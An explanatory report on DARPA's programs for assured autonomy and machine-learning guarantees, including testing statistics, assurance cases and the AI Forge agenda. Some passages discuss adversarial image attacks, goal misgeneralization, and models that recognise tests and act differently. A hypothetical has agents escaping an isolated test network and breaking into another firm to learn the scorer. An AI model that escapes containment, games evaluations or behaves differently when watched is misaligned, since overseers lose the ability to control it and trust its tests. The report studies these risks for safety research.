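# DARPA's programs on assured autonomy and robust machine learning

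## DARPA research programs and the parts of a guarantee

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the branch of the US Department of Defense that funds early, high-risk research. The government created it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, so that no other country's technology would take the United States by surprise again. DARPA contracts the research out to universities, companies and other organisations.

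Since 2017 DARPA has funded five programs that try to provide guarantees for machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Assured Autonomy concerned vehicles that rely on such software to see or steer, and GARD concerned attempts to deceive it. ANSR and CLARA combine learning with logical reasoning. AI Quantified is about generative models, such as those that write text. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the agency funded the program of that name, the oldest of the five, because military users need predictable behaviour and the usual learning techniques "lack the necessary mathematical framework to provide guarantees on correctness".

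### How a program runs

A DARPA program has a fixed term and begins with a conjecture that a program manager wants to test. Program managers are specialists who usually join the agency for three to five years. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, they conceive, plan and oversee the work, and every program starts from answers to the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions that the agency uses to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

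DARPA's *AIQ* explicitly states the conjecture behind the AI Quantified program, which is that mathematical foundations, together with better measurement and modelling, will guarantee what an AI system can do, when the capability will or will not appear, and why. The conjecture could turn out to be false, and the program funds research to test it.

A DARPA program can continue after the manager who conceived it leaves. Sandeep Neema conceived both Assured Autonomy and ANSR and worked at the agency from July 2016 to September 2022, according to DARPA's *Dr Sandeep Neema*. He left about three months after DARPA called for ANSR proposals. Alvaro Velasquez was in charge of ANSR by the time DARPA announced the research teams in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023).

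The call is public, and DARPA usually issues it as a broad agency announcement. According to an older DARPA contracting page, these announcements state the agency's research interests and selection criteria and invite proposals from anyone capable of meeting the government's needs. The call divides the program into work packages called technical areas. The Assured Autonomy program had four. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective bidders, lists them as tools to design and verify systems with learned parts, software to monitor those systems while they run, methods to keep the safety argument up to date, and vehicles on which to test all of these.

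DARPA often funds several teams in one technical area. *The DARPA Model*, a book on the agency's methods, explains that nobody knows which approach to a new technology will work, so the manager funds a portfolio of approaches and holds joint meetings where the teams learn from each other. Another reason for having several teams is that some capabilities need complementary parts.

Work proceeds in phases with goals attached. Assured Autonomy had one phase of 18 months and two of 15. Neema suggested that the monitoring software should add an overhead of 50 percent in the first phase, 30 in the second and 10 in the third. He labelled these figures as illustrations and told bidders to propose metrics suited to their own approach. That makes it harder to compare targets with results later, since each team could use different metrics. CLARA has firmer targets. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning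 for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) set them for the whole program, over phases of 15 and 9 months. One of them requires fully verifiable systems with an error rate no higher than the state of the art. Each team and the evaluators jointly identify what the state of the art is, which leaves some room for negotiation.

The evaluators are only partly separate from the teams that develop the technology. In Assured Autonomy, an organisation that won the contract for a test vehicle could not work on the other three technical areas, even as a subcontractor. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) names Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army ground-vehicle centre as the leaders of the evaluation. But these evaluators also had to write the test problems, teach the other teams about the vehicles and apply the teams' results to them. CLARA's independent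 validation team may be even less separate from the developers. Under Grosof's plan, it may start before the competing teams and develop a reasoning system they could build on. If they did, it would later validate work based partly on its own software. This overlap is probably a sensible way to get things working in exploratory research, but it provides a weaker check than an outside certifier would. AI Quantified is arranged differently. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a university's summary of the call, mentions a government team that joins the contractors to test the hypothesis.

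The last step is transfer to a user, which DARPA calls transition. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said that some of the program's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's *GARD* also lists a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset and training materials that researchers outside government can use. These transfers do not show that anyone has fielded a system with the software. Turek described DARPA as "very early in the research pipeline".

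DARPA lets its contractors publish fundamental research but restricts disclosure of the performance characteristics of military systems. A number may therefore be missing from the published results because a team never reached the goal, never measured its performance, or could not release the figure.

### The five programs

Four of the programs come from the Information Innovation Office, which DARPA renamed the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026 (DARPA, 2026). CLARA comes from the Defense Sciences Office.

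The start dates of these programs are clearer than their end dates. Neema's schedule for Assured Autonomy ran from May 2018 to April 2022, but *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, still listed William Martin as project lead in May 2022. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) records that the call for GARD went out in February 2019 under Hava Siegelmann. A manager named Draper spoke for the program in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. DefenseScoop reported plans to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024.

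ANSR opened with DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), and its budget is the best evidence of its status. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), the budget was $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. The firm's analyst attributed the 2026 drop to a move between budget lines and, likely, to the program nearing completion.

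DARPA (2024) introduced AI Quantified in May 2024 with Patrick Shafto as manager, and issued the call, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024), on 4 June. The program was under way a year later, when SRI International won a contract listed in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, an aggregator's list, still included ANSR and AI Quantified in August 2026, but this is weak evidence that the programs were still active because such lists become outdated. DARPA issued the call for CLARA in February 2026, according to its *CLARA*, and later moved the planned start to 22 June (DARPA, 2026). No public award notice confirms that work began then.

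| Program | Start | Status in October 2026 | Manager | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Briefing for bidders August 2017; planned start May 2018 | Past its planned end (April 2022) | Neema, later Martin | Assurance for vehicles with learned components, from design through operation |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | Call 12 February 2019 | Planned wind-down in fiscal 2024; no budget request for 2025 | Siegelmann, later Draper | Defences that work against broad categories of attack |
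| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | Call 1 June 2022; teams announced September 2023 | Probably near its end | Neema, then Velasquez | Trustworthy systems that combine learning with symbolic reasoning |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | Call 4 June 2024; SRI contract 15 May 2025 | Probably under way | Shafto | Mathematical guarantees of what generative models can do |
| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | Call 10 February 2026; planned start 22 June 2026 | Start unconfirmed | Grosof | Systems of many learned and reasoning parts, with proofs of their answers |

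An earlier program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), applied formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) to vehicle software. DARPA (2024) lists it first among its secure-software efforts.

### Learned components and specifications

HACMS dealt with code that people had written, while the newer programs deal with learning-enabled components, which are system parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. The typical one is a neural network, a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the output an estimate of an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway and its angle to that line.

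The calculation consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero, so the unit outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights are set by a training procedure, not by an engineer. The procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, called the training data, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. An engineer can print out every weight afterwards and still not know what the network will do with an image unlike the examples.

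Test scores have the same limitation. Suppose a network misjudges one image in a hundred from a set of photographs taken at one airfield on clear mornings. That error rate applies only to clear mornings at that airfield. At dusk, in rain or with a scratched lens, the real rate may be far higher. A difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. An ordinary network returns an estimate for a dusk image just as it does for the others, with no warning of the shift, so Neema included detecting such shifts among the monitoring software's tasks.

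A guarantee also needs a specification, a written, checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. "From brake release to the holding line, the nose wheel stays within ten metres of the centreline" is a specification because anyone with a log of positions can check it, while "taxi safely" is too vague to check. Specifications are fairly easy to write for a vehicle's motion but very hard to write for perception, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a fuel truck. Velasquez encountered this difficulty when he informally defined trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". A guarantee covers only what the specification contains, so trust in his sense requires more than any guarantee can provide.

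### The four parts

DARPA's managers have used the word "assurance" in different senses. In 2017, Neema defined it as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". In 2026, Grosof used it to mean something much stronger, verifiability with strong explainability, achieved through automatic proofs. A workable meaning between the two is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Whether the confidence is justified depends on four parts of the guarantee: the property it claims, the conditions under which the property should hold, the object it applies to, and its strength.

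The property is whatever the specification states, and it may apply to a component or to the whole vehicle. The distinction matters because a network can occasionally misjudge an aircraft's position while the aircraft still stays on the pavement. The conditions might include speed, weather, the state of the camera, and what an attacker can change. The object is either a mathematical model or the real machine, and proofs apply to the model. In Neema's account of the best practice for systems without learning, the validity of assurance is "limited only by the accuracy of models and test coverage", but these are substantial limits.

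Guarantees come in three grades of strength. A proof covers every case in a stated set. A probability bound allows failures but limits how often they occur. A record of tests covers only the runs already made, so strictly it is evidence for a guarantee rather than a guarantee, although it often has to be used in place of one.

Assured Autonomy teams worked with Boeing on a version of the claim "the aircraft stays on the taxiway", using a flight simulator and a small test aircraft. With invented numbers, a proof of such a claim would show that if the modelled aircraft starts within two metres of the centreline, with a heading within five degrees of it, and the network's position estimate is never off by more than one metre, the aircraft stays within ten metres of the centreline throughout the run. The proof would allow no exceptions, however rare, but it would cover only the modelled equations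 of motion and estimation errors of up to one metre. If the real aircraft slides on ice, or glare pushes the network's error to three metres, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the aircraft.

The probability version of the guarantee is that, with 95 percent confidence, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than one in 1,000 taxi runs drawn at random from this airfield's summer operations. The object can be the real aircraft, and the evidence can be a simple count of failures. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the chance of n runs without a failure would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 2,995. So 2,995 independent runs without a failure are enough. This evidence doesn't cover winter runs, which are another case of distribution shift.

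Neema estimated that current practice takes 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, and another of his illustrative goals was to cut that to a thousandth, or 10 to 100, by the last phase. By the same arithmetic, 100 trials without a failure support only the claim that fewer than about 3 percent of trials fail, and 10 support only the claim that fewer than about 26 percent do. Any stronger claim has to draw on proofs and simulations as well as the trials, and both depend on models.

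As a record of tests, the sentence would read, "In 40 runs on three dry days in June, the aircraft never left the taxiway." DARPA's 2020 account of the Boeing trials belongs to this grade. It describes the live aircraft finding a way around an obstacle and stopping when the camera feed was noisy or obscured. The account doesn't give the number of runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Unlike the proof, such a record covers the real machine, with its actual tyres, camera and software.

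HRL Laboratories, a company that worked on a military ground vehicle in the same program, tried to connect the two. Its team wrote computer-checked safety proofs about mathematical models of the learned components, and added a monitor that measured how far the running system deviated from the models. The proofs count as evidence about the real vehicle only while the deviation stays within the limits they assume.

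## What the programs treat as the danger

DARPA's case for funding this kind of evidence, which Neema put together for Assured Autonomy in 2017, is that the armed forces need autonomous systems but will not use them without trust. Trust needs assurance, and learned components have no mathematical basis for it. The danger is therefore a machine whose behaviour nobody can vouch for in advance. GARD later added the danger of an adversary who manipulates what the machine sees, and AI Quantified added the danger of a model that answers a question correctly and then fails when someone rewords the question.

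### From military need to assurance

The need for autonomy comes from the armed forces' plans. Neema cites an Army strategy for 2015 to 2040 that relies on autonomous systems for supply, cyber defence, protecting troops and reducing soldiers' mental workload. He adds that partial autonomy helps little, because the operator still has to supervise the machine closely, and that sharing control with it creates other problems. Assured Autonomy took this need for granted. Anyone who thinks people should stay at the controls of military vehicles can reject that premise, and the program's technical results have no bearing on the disagreement.

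Neema's discussion of trust relies on a June 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. The board wanted users to have grounds to believe that a system would do its job and that using it would not lead to "high-regret, unintended consequences". It predicted that nobody would adopt autonomous systems without such trust. The prediction is doubtful, because people often trust machines on little evidence. Neema's slide includes a picture credited to a newspaper report on the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla that was steering itself. Federal investigators later blamed that crash partly on the driver's over-reliance on the automation.

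The crash is a better argument for assurance. Users may trust a machine without assurance, but they cannot know whether it deserves their trust. Engineers have traditionally obtained assurance by following strict safety standards during development and then testing the finished system for compliance. Neema pointed out that these standards mostly assume that a person is in control and that the machine stops learning once it enters service. In his example, engineers can provide assurance for a manual brake-by-wire system, in which the pedal sends an electrical signal to the brakes, but not for a car that brakes by itself to avoid collisions. Such a car uses a camera, a trained network that interprets the picture and a controller that keeps learning how the car responds.

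The claim that machine learning lacks the mathematics for guarantees was too strong, taken literally, even in 2017. Statistical learning theory, which dates from around 1970, bounds a trained model's error on new examples from the same source as its training data. But the classical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks, and they no longer apply once the data shift. Neema wanted useful guarantees for vehicles outside their training conditions, and the claim is much more defensible if it is limited to those.

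### Whether testing could be enough

DARPA's argument also needs the premise that testing alone cannot be enough, because an engineer could accept all four steps and still propose testing the vehicle until everyone is satisfied. Neema gave two reasons for this premise, which are easy to confuse.

The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), by a Pentagon group on testing autonomous systems, calls it "an unachievable goal" to test every possible state and every range of inputs, in a passage that Neema quotes. Even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nobody can test ordinary software on every input either, but programmers can let one test stand for a whole class of inputs because they can see in the code that the software treats the class alike. They can't see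 that in a network's weights, so the impossibility of testing every input matters more for learned components.

The other reason concerns testing on a sample. The count of 2,995 clean taxi runs follows from a general rule, which assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of failure and that no trial affects another. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that would give such a run a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

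The same bound works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Civil aviation regulators commonly require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would require three billion hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the test would take about 3,400 years. Neema's figure for current practice, 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, supports a bound between 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 100,000 per trial. That may be good enough for a cheap, expendable drone, but it falls far short of the airliner standard.

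Neema's illustration was "11B miles, 500 years, $6B". The miles and years come from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They compared the cars with American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock, all year, at an average of 25 miles an hour, or 21.9 million miles a year.

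| What the test has to show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', from a record without a failure | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20 percent, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
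| A rate better than human drivers', if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles come from the 3/n bound again, as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would still average about 2.4 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 9 percent chance of having none. The test in the last row is much longer because Kalra and Paddock required an 80 percent chance that a fleet this much safer would pass. The distance is λ₁ × (2.487 / (λ₀ − λ₁))², where λ₀ is the human death rate, λ₁ is the fleet's, and 2.487 combines the required confidence with the required chance of passing. This gives 11.3 billion miles, which would take 518 years to drive. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

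Young (2020) objected in *Automated Driving System Safety* that this kind of estimate uses the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes to count. The objection matters little for the 11 billion figure, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance, enough for the approximation to be reasonable. It is much more serious for very safe cars. For a fleet 90 percent safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 70 million miles, which is too low, because even a perfect record takes 275 million.

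The size of the fleet matters more. With 10,000 cars instead of 100, the 500 years would shrink to about five. But such a fleet would look more like a product already in use than a test, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could show before release. They also assumed that the cars would not change during the test. Developers fix faults as they find them, so part of the record would come from earlier versions of the car.

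So the premise that testing is not enough holds for rare and catastrophic failures before deployment, but for ordinary crashes, testing can settle the matter in a few years. The premise also doesn't show that proof can supply what testing lacks. Kalra and Paddock listed mathematical modelling alongside simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies as supplements to testing, and expected uncertainty to remain after all of them. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios" when a system contains AI components whose workings nobody can inspect. It recommends testing repeatedly, combining the evidence and continuing to check it.

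### Attackers and reworded questions

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. An attacker makes that assumption false. If a network misreads one image in a million, a random test will almost never reveal the fault, but an attacker who can search for that image needs to find it only once. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an altered stop sign that a person could easily read but that software took for a 45 mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A self-driving car relying on that software would have accelerated through the junction.

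Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, said that the field had "rushed ahead" and paid little attention to such weaknesses. Existing defences worked only against the specific attacks their designers had in mind, so GARD was to look for defences against the many attacks possible in a given scenario. She wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived", which is a far stronger demand than a low failure rate. Meeting it requires first deciding what an attacker can change.

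Generative models break the same assumption without any attacker. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) describes chatbots that give a completely different answer when a question is slightly reworded or its words are reordered. Shafto, the manager of AI Quantified, compared current evaluations to the quizzes that teachers give people. A teacher can usually assume that a pupil who solves a problem can also solve a reworded version, but there is no basis for assuming this of these models. If a model answers 3,000 questions without a mistake, its error rate is below about one in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence, for questions drawn from the same source. But people will phrase their questions in ways the source does not contain. Shafto therefore wanted guarantees about generalisation, meaning performance beyond the questions in the test.

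### Failures that a correct guarantee can miss

In all three cases, someone knows what the system should do and the system fails to do it. A system can also fail by meeting a specification that is wrong. The ten-metre specification for a taxiing aircraft is flawed in this way, because an aircraft that never releases its brakes satisfies it. Engineers deal with this by adding a liveness property, a requirement that something useful eventually happens, and Neema asked bidders for ways to verify such properties. But engineers still have to notice what the specification is missing, which gets harder as the task gets broader.

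A highly capable system can also steadily pursue a goal nobody specified. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on a video game in which the reward was a coin, always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program skilfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Distribution shift is part of the explanation, but the program kept its skill and used it to pursue the wrong goal, whereas a camera network at dusk gets worse at its job.

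If a more capable system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, the tests are not a sample of its behaviour in use, however many are run. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may not help either, because the inputs can be ordinary.

Some failures would be hard to classify. Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) can break into computers. The company believes the test network is isolated, but the agents get out and break into another firm's systems to learn how the test's scorer works.

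This behaviour could come from a badly written specification. If the evaluation rewards a high score, it also rewards finding out how the scoring works, and nothing in the score makes an outside firm off limits. The behaviour could equally come from an aim that nobody specified, since no one asked the agents to investigate the scorer.

Part of such a failure fits DARPA's notion of danger quite well, because the evaluation assumes that the agents are isolated and they turn out not to be. "No agent sends data outside the test network" is a specification that software can check, and a barrier could enforce it without anyone knowing the agents' goals. But the specification is simple only because these agents don't need outside access. An agent that does office work needs e-mail and the web, so its specification would have to distinguish a legitimate request from an attack, and nobody has a general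 definition of that difference.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think assurance methods can extend to AI systems that may be more capable than the people overseeing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a guarantee for such systems from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof that an aircraft stays on the taxiway has the same structure, with equations of motion as the world model and a ten-metre limit as the specification.

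This approach is appealing because nobody has to work out what the AI is aiming at. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program can check a proof that an untrusted AI has written. If the AI cannot prove that its plan is safe, the operators don't carry it out. The same AI systems might also help people write the world models, which would otherwise take far too much labour. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, adopted this approach in its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple designed. The program began with bounded applications, such as managing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have good models.

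Critics reply that nobody can write the world model or the specification for the worst dangers. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to the physical world only as far as its symbols describe that world accurately. Proving that a newly designed molecule will harm no one would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biology can provide, and measurements of the bodies in question. Supporters can answer that a specification could forbid whatever the model cannot show to be safe, and that a guarantee could be probabilistic. But a probability calculated from a wrong model is also wrong, and a sufficiently cautious specification would forbid much of what people want a capable AI to do.

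The disagreement is over how many serious harms a simple property can rule out. Containment is the supporters' best case. The system to be modeled is largely software, which is already written in a formal language, so the model can match it fairly closely. Persuasion is probably their worst case, because an AI can talk a person into something harmful without breaking any rule about networks or files, and there are no equations for predicting how a person will act on what the AI says.

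### AI Forge

DARPA's earlier initiative AI Forward focused on trustworthiness. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, published by DARPA, describes trustworthy AI as technology that operates reliably and interacts appropriately with people, which adds little to Assured Autonomy's notion of danger. The agency went further with its next initiative, AI Forge, a joint program with the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) and NSF's *AI Forge* both list AI interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), AI control and adversarial robustness as the fields the program covers.

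The program's research agenda, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), widens the agency's notion of danger. DARPA and its partners drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, and the agenda describes many AI failures as "failures of intent". Some arise because the training objective does not capture what people wanted, and others because a capability that worked in training fails badly in a new situation. One challenge, on closed environments that limit what an agent can do, assumes that the agent may be untrustworthy because its learned goals differ from its operator's. Another concerns agents that recognise a test and exploit it, and calls for evaluations that keep changing and look for deception.

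The proposed remedies draw heavily on the older programs. DARPA wants closed environments that are provably secure, monitors that intervene while an agent is running, and an assurance case that brings the evidence together. The agenda suggests requiring prior approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing the rest later, because checking every action in advance would slow agents down too much. Another proposal is to train models to recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help. That should reduce errors in unfamiliar conditions, but it offers less protection against a system with the wrong goal, because such a system may not be uncertain.

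DARPA defines "AI control" as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had used the term in 2023 for safeguards that should work even if the model deliberately tries to defeat them. The challenge on closed environments is close to Redwood's meaning, while most of the other challenges under the "AI control" heading are about making the model reliable.

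The case for autonomy is unchanged. The hypothesis on the program's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, is that this research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. The agenda's position is that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and it calls for research to make such learning secure. Neema had also wanted to make autonomy usable, but his program did not have to address whether a system might be working against its operator.

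AI Forge has a plan and funding but no results yet. *United States*, a Pentagon release reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists the program as a $40 million joint project with NSF. *About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's online platform, listed 129 participating institutions in late August 2026 but no active projects or published outcomes. Projects are to last 12 months, and the first round capped each budget at $1.5 million. A second set of challenges on the GovSignals site adds a fourth field, AI assurance, which includes keeping the case for trusting a system valid as conditions change. It also adds a challenge to the AI control field, about AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

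## Continual assurance and the assurance case

The Assured Autonomy program tried to replace one-time approval of a vehicle with what Neema called continual assurance. At design time, engineers give provisional assurance that the vehicle is safe and works correctly. They and their software then monitor, evaluate and update that assurance during operation, as the vehicle and its surroundings change.

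Certification normally happens once. According to Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that led one of the program's teams, civil aviation processes are based on the assumption that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. That assumption does not fit a vehicle that keeps learning. Even a network that has stopped learning can lose its assurance if its inputs come to differ from its training data (distribution shift). The network that steered the program's taxiing aircraft had finished learning before it was used, so the published work on it deals mainly with changes in the aircraft's surroundings.

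### Conditional evidence

The program built on the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the method to Britain in the 1970s, where a government committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. Oil platform operators, railways, the armed forces and carmakers later adopted the method.

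The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases, since a standard essentially specifies only which evidence to produce. This makes assurance cases attractive for machine learning, where standards are still missing. In 2026, Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* described the main aviation standard for learned software, ED-324/ARP6983, as still in development.

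Neema's central idea was that evidence about a learned component holds only under certain conditions. Test results for a network apply only while it receives images like those in the test, so a monitor has to check the images during operation. If they differ too much, software called a guard has to enforce the safety limits.

All engineering evidence depends on the conditions in which it was gathered. A brake test on a dry road, for example, is little help in predicting how the brake will perform on ice. Engineers can use physics to list most of the conditions that matter for a brake, but nobody can list the images that a network will misjudge. The monitor therefore has to rely on a substitute, such as how closely an image resembles the training data, even though a network can misjudge a familiar-looking image or correctly judge a strange one.

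### The four technical areas and their goals

Conditional evidence connected the program's four technical areas. The design and verification teams produced this evidence and stated its conditions, using proofs as well as simulations that push a system towards unexpected behaviour. The monitoring teams wrote software to check the conditions and worked on algorithms that stay within safety limits while they learn. The dynamic assurance teams combined all of this into an assurance case that software could evaluate while the test vehicles were operating.

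Neema illustrated the plan with an uncrewed ship that trails another vessel without hitting anything. In the first phase, the ship would learn to recognise objects, and the teams would argue that it obeys the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In the second phase, it would learn pursuit tactics by trial and error, and the teams would have to show that it still obeys the rules. In the third, it would learn how both ships move, and the demonstration would move from simulation to a physical stand-in.

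His illustrative targets for monitoring overhead and physical trials belong to a longer list of goals:

| Goal | Practice in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions that the design tools can handle | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Monitoring overhead | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
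| Physical trials, as a share of current practice | 10,000–100,000 trials | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A state dimension is one of the quantities that describe the system at a given moment, such as its speed or heading. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 is much harder because a method that divided each quantity into ten ranges would have 10²⁰ combinations to check at 20 dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ at 100. The tools would need a way to avoid checking every combination individually. Monitoring overhead is the extra load that monitoring puts on the vehicle's computing resources.

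Meeting the goal for conditional evidence also makes it less likely that all of an assurance case's conditions hold at once. If each of 1,000 conditions holds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, all of them hold at once only 37 percent of the time. A case this large is useful only if few single failures would invalidate the main claim, or if the conditions fail much less often than in this example.

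The last goal would leave 10 to 100 physical trials. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an example of a requirement such trials might have to support: an aircraft should run off the side of the runway no more than once in a million taxi operations. By the 3/n rule, showing this through trials alone would take about three million runs without such an event. Nearly all of the support would therefore have to come from proof and simulation.

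So few trials are also a poor check on the models behind the proofs and simulations. If the models are badly wrong and the aircraft leaves the runway in 1 percent of runs, there is still a 37 percent chance that 100 trials would show no failure, and a 90 percent chance that 10 trials would show none.

### An assurance case for a taxiing aircraft

A small case for the claim "the aircraft stays on the pavement while taxiing" could combine three supporting claims. The numbers are invented.

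| Supporting claim | Evidence | Condition to check in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The network's position estimate is within one metre of the truth | Its errors on 5,000 test images from clear mornings | The camera images resemble the test images |
| With estimates that accurate, the steering keeps the nose wheel within ten metres of the centreline | A proof about the equations of motion | Speed is below 25 knots and the tyres grip as the equations assume |
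| Every wheel is on the pavement whenever the nose wheel is within ten metres of the centreline | A survey of the taxiway and drawings of the aircraft | None that changes during a run |

All three are necessary. The test images are slightly weak evidence for the claim they support, because even if all 5,000 estimates were within a metre, they would show only that larger errors are rare. An engineer would also have to show that the steering tolerates an occasional bad estimate.

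If the light fades during the run and the images stop resembling the test set, the evidence for the network's accuracy no longer applies, although the network may still be accurate. The proof about the steering remains correct, but it assumes an accurate estimate, and no evidence now supports that assumption. The survey is unaffected. The main claim is therefore unsupported, even though the aircraft may be exactly on the centreline.

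The aircraft therefore needs a fallback with its own supporting argument. It could brake, and tests on dry pavement might show that it stops before the edge if the alarm comes while it is within ten metres of the centreline. Those tests would then support the main claim in place of the original evidence. If the pavement is also wet, the braking tests don't apply either, and nobody has good reason to expect the aircraft to stay on the pavement. Between runs, engineers could test the network on dusk images and either widen the condition or retrain the network.

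### From static to dynamic cases

A traditional assurance case is a static document, completed before the system enters service and read by a person. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes software that keeps a case connected to the running system. All three researchers worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Denney and Pai had earlier held an Assured Autonomy contract. Engineers write a condition in a simple formal language and attach it to an item of evidence. The condition might be that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps, or that an anomaly score for a network's inputs is below 20.

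The software colours each item green for high confidence, orange for uncertain or red for little or no confidence, and passes the colours up the argument. A claim that depends on several others turns green only if all of them are green. A strict rule turns it red if any supporting claim is red, while a permissive rule does so only if at least one is red and none is green. The taxiing case at dusk would be red under the strict rule but not under the permissive one, because the survey is still green. The strict rule is right for this case because no survey can make up for a network that estimates position wrongly. The permissive rule would give fewer alarms, but it makes sense only where the supporting claims can partly replace each other.

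Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) argued in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that written assurance arguments exist mainly to persuade people and should change only between missions. Software that has to act during a mission needs assurance in a form it can compute with. Denney and colleagues also caution against frequent rewriting, because an argument that needs correcting after operation was invalid from the start. In their view, operation should mostly confirm the original case.

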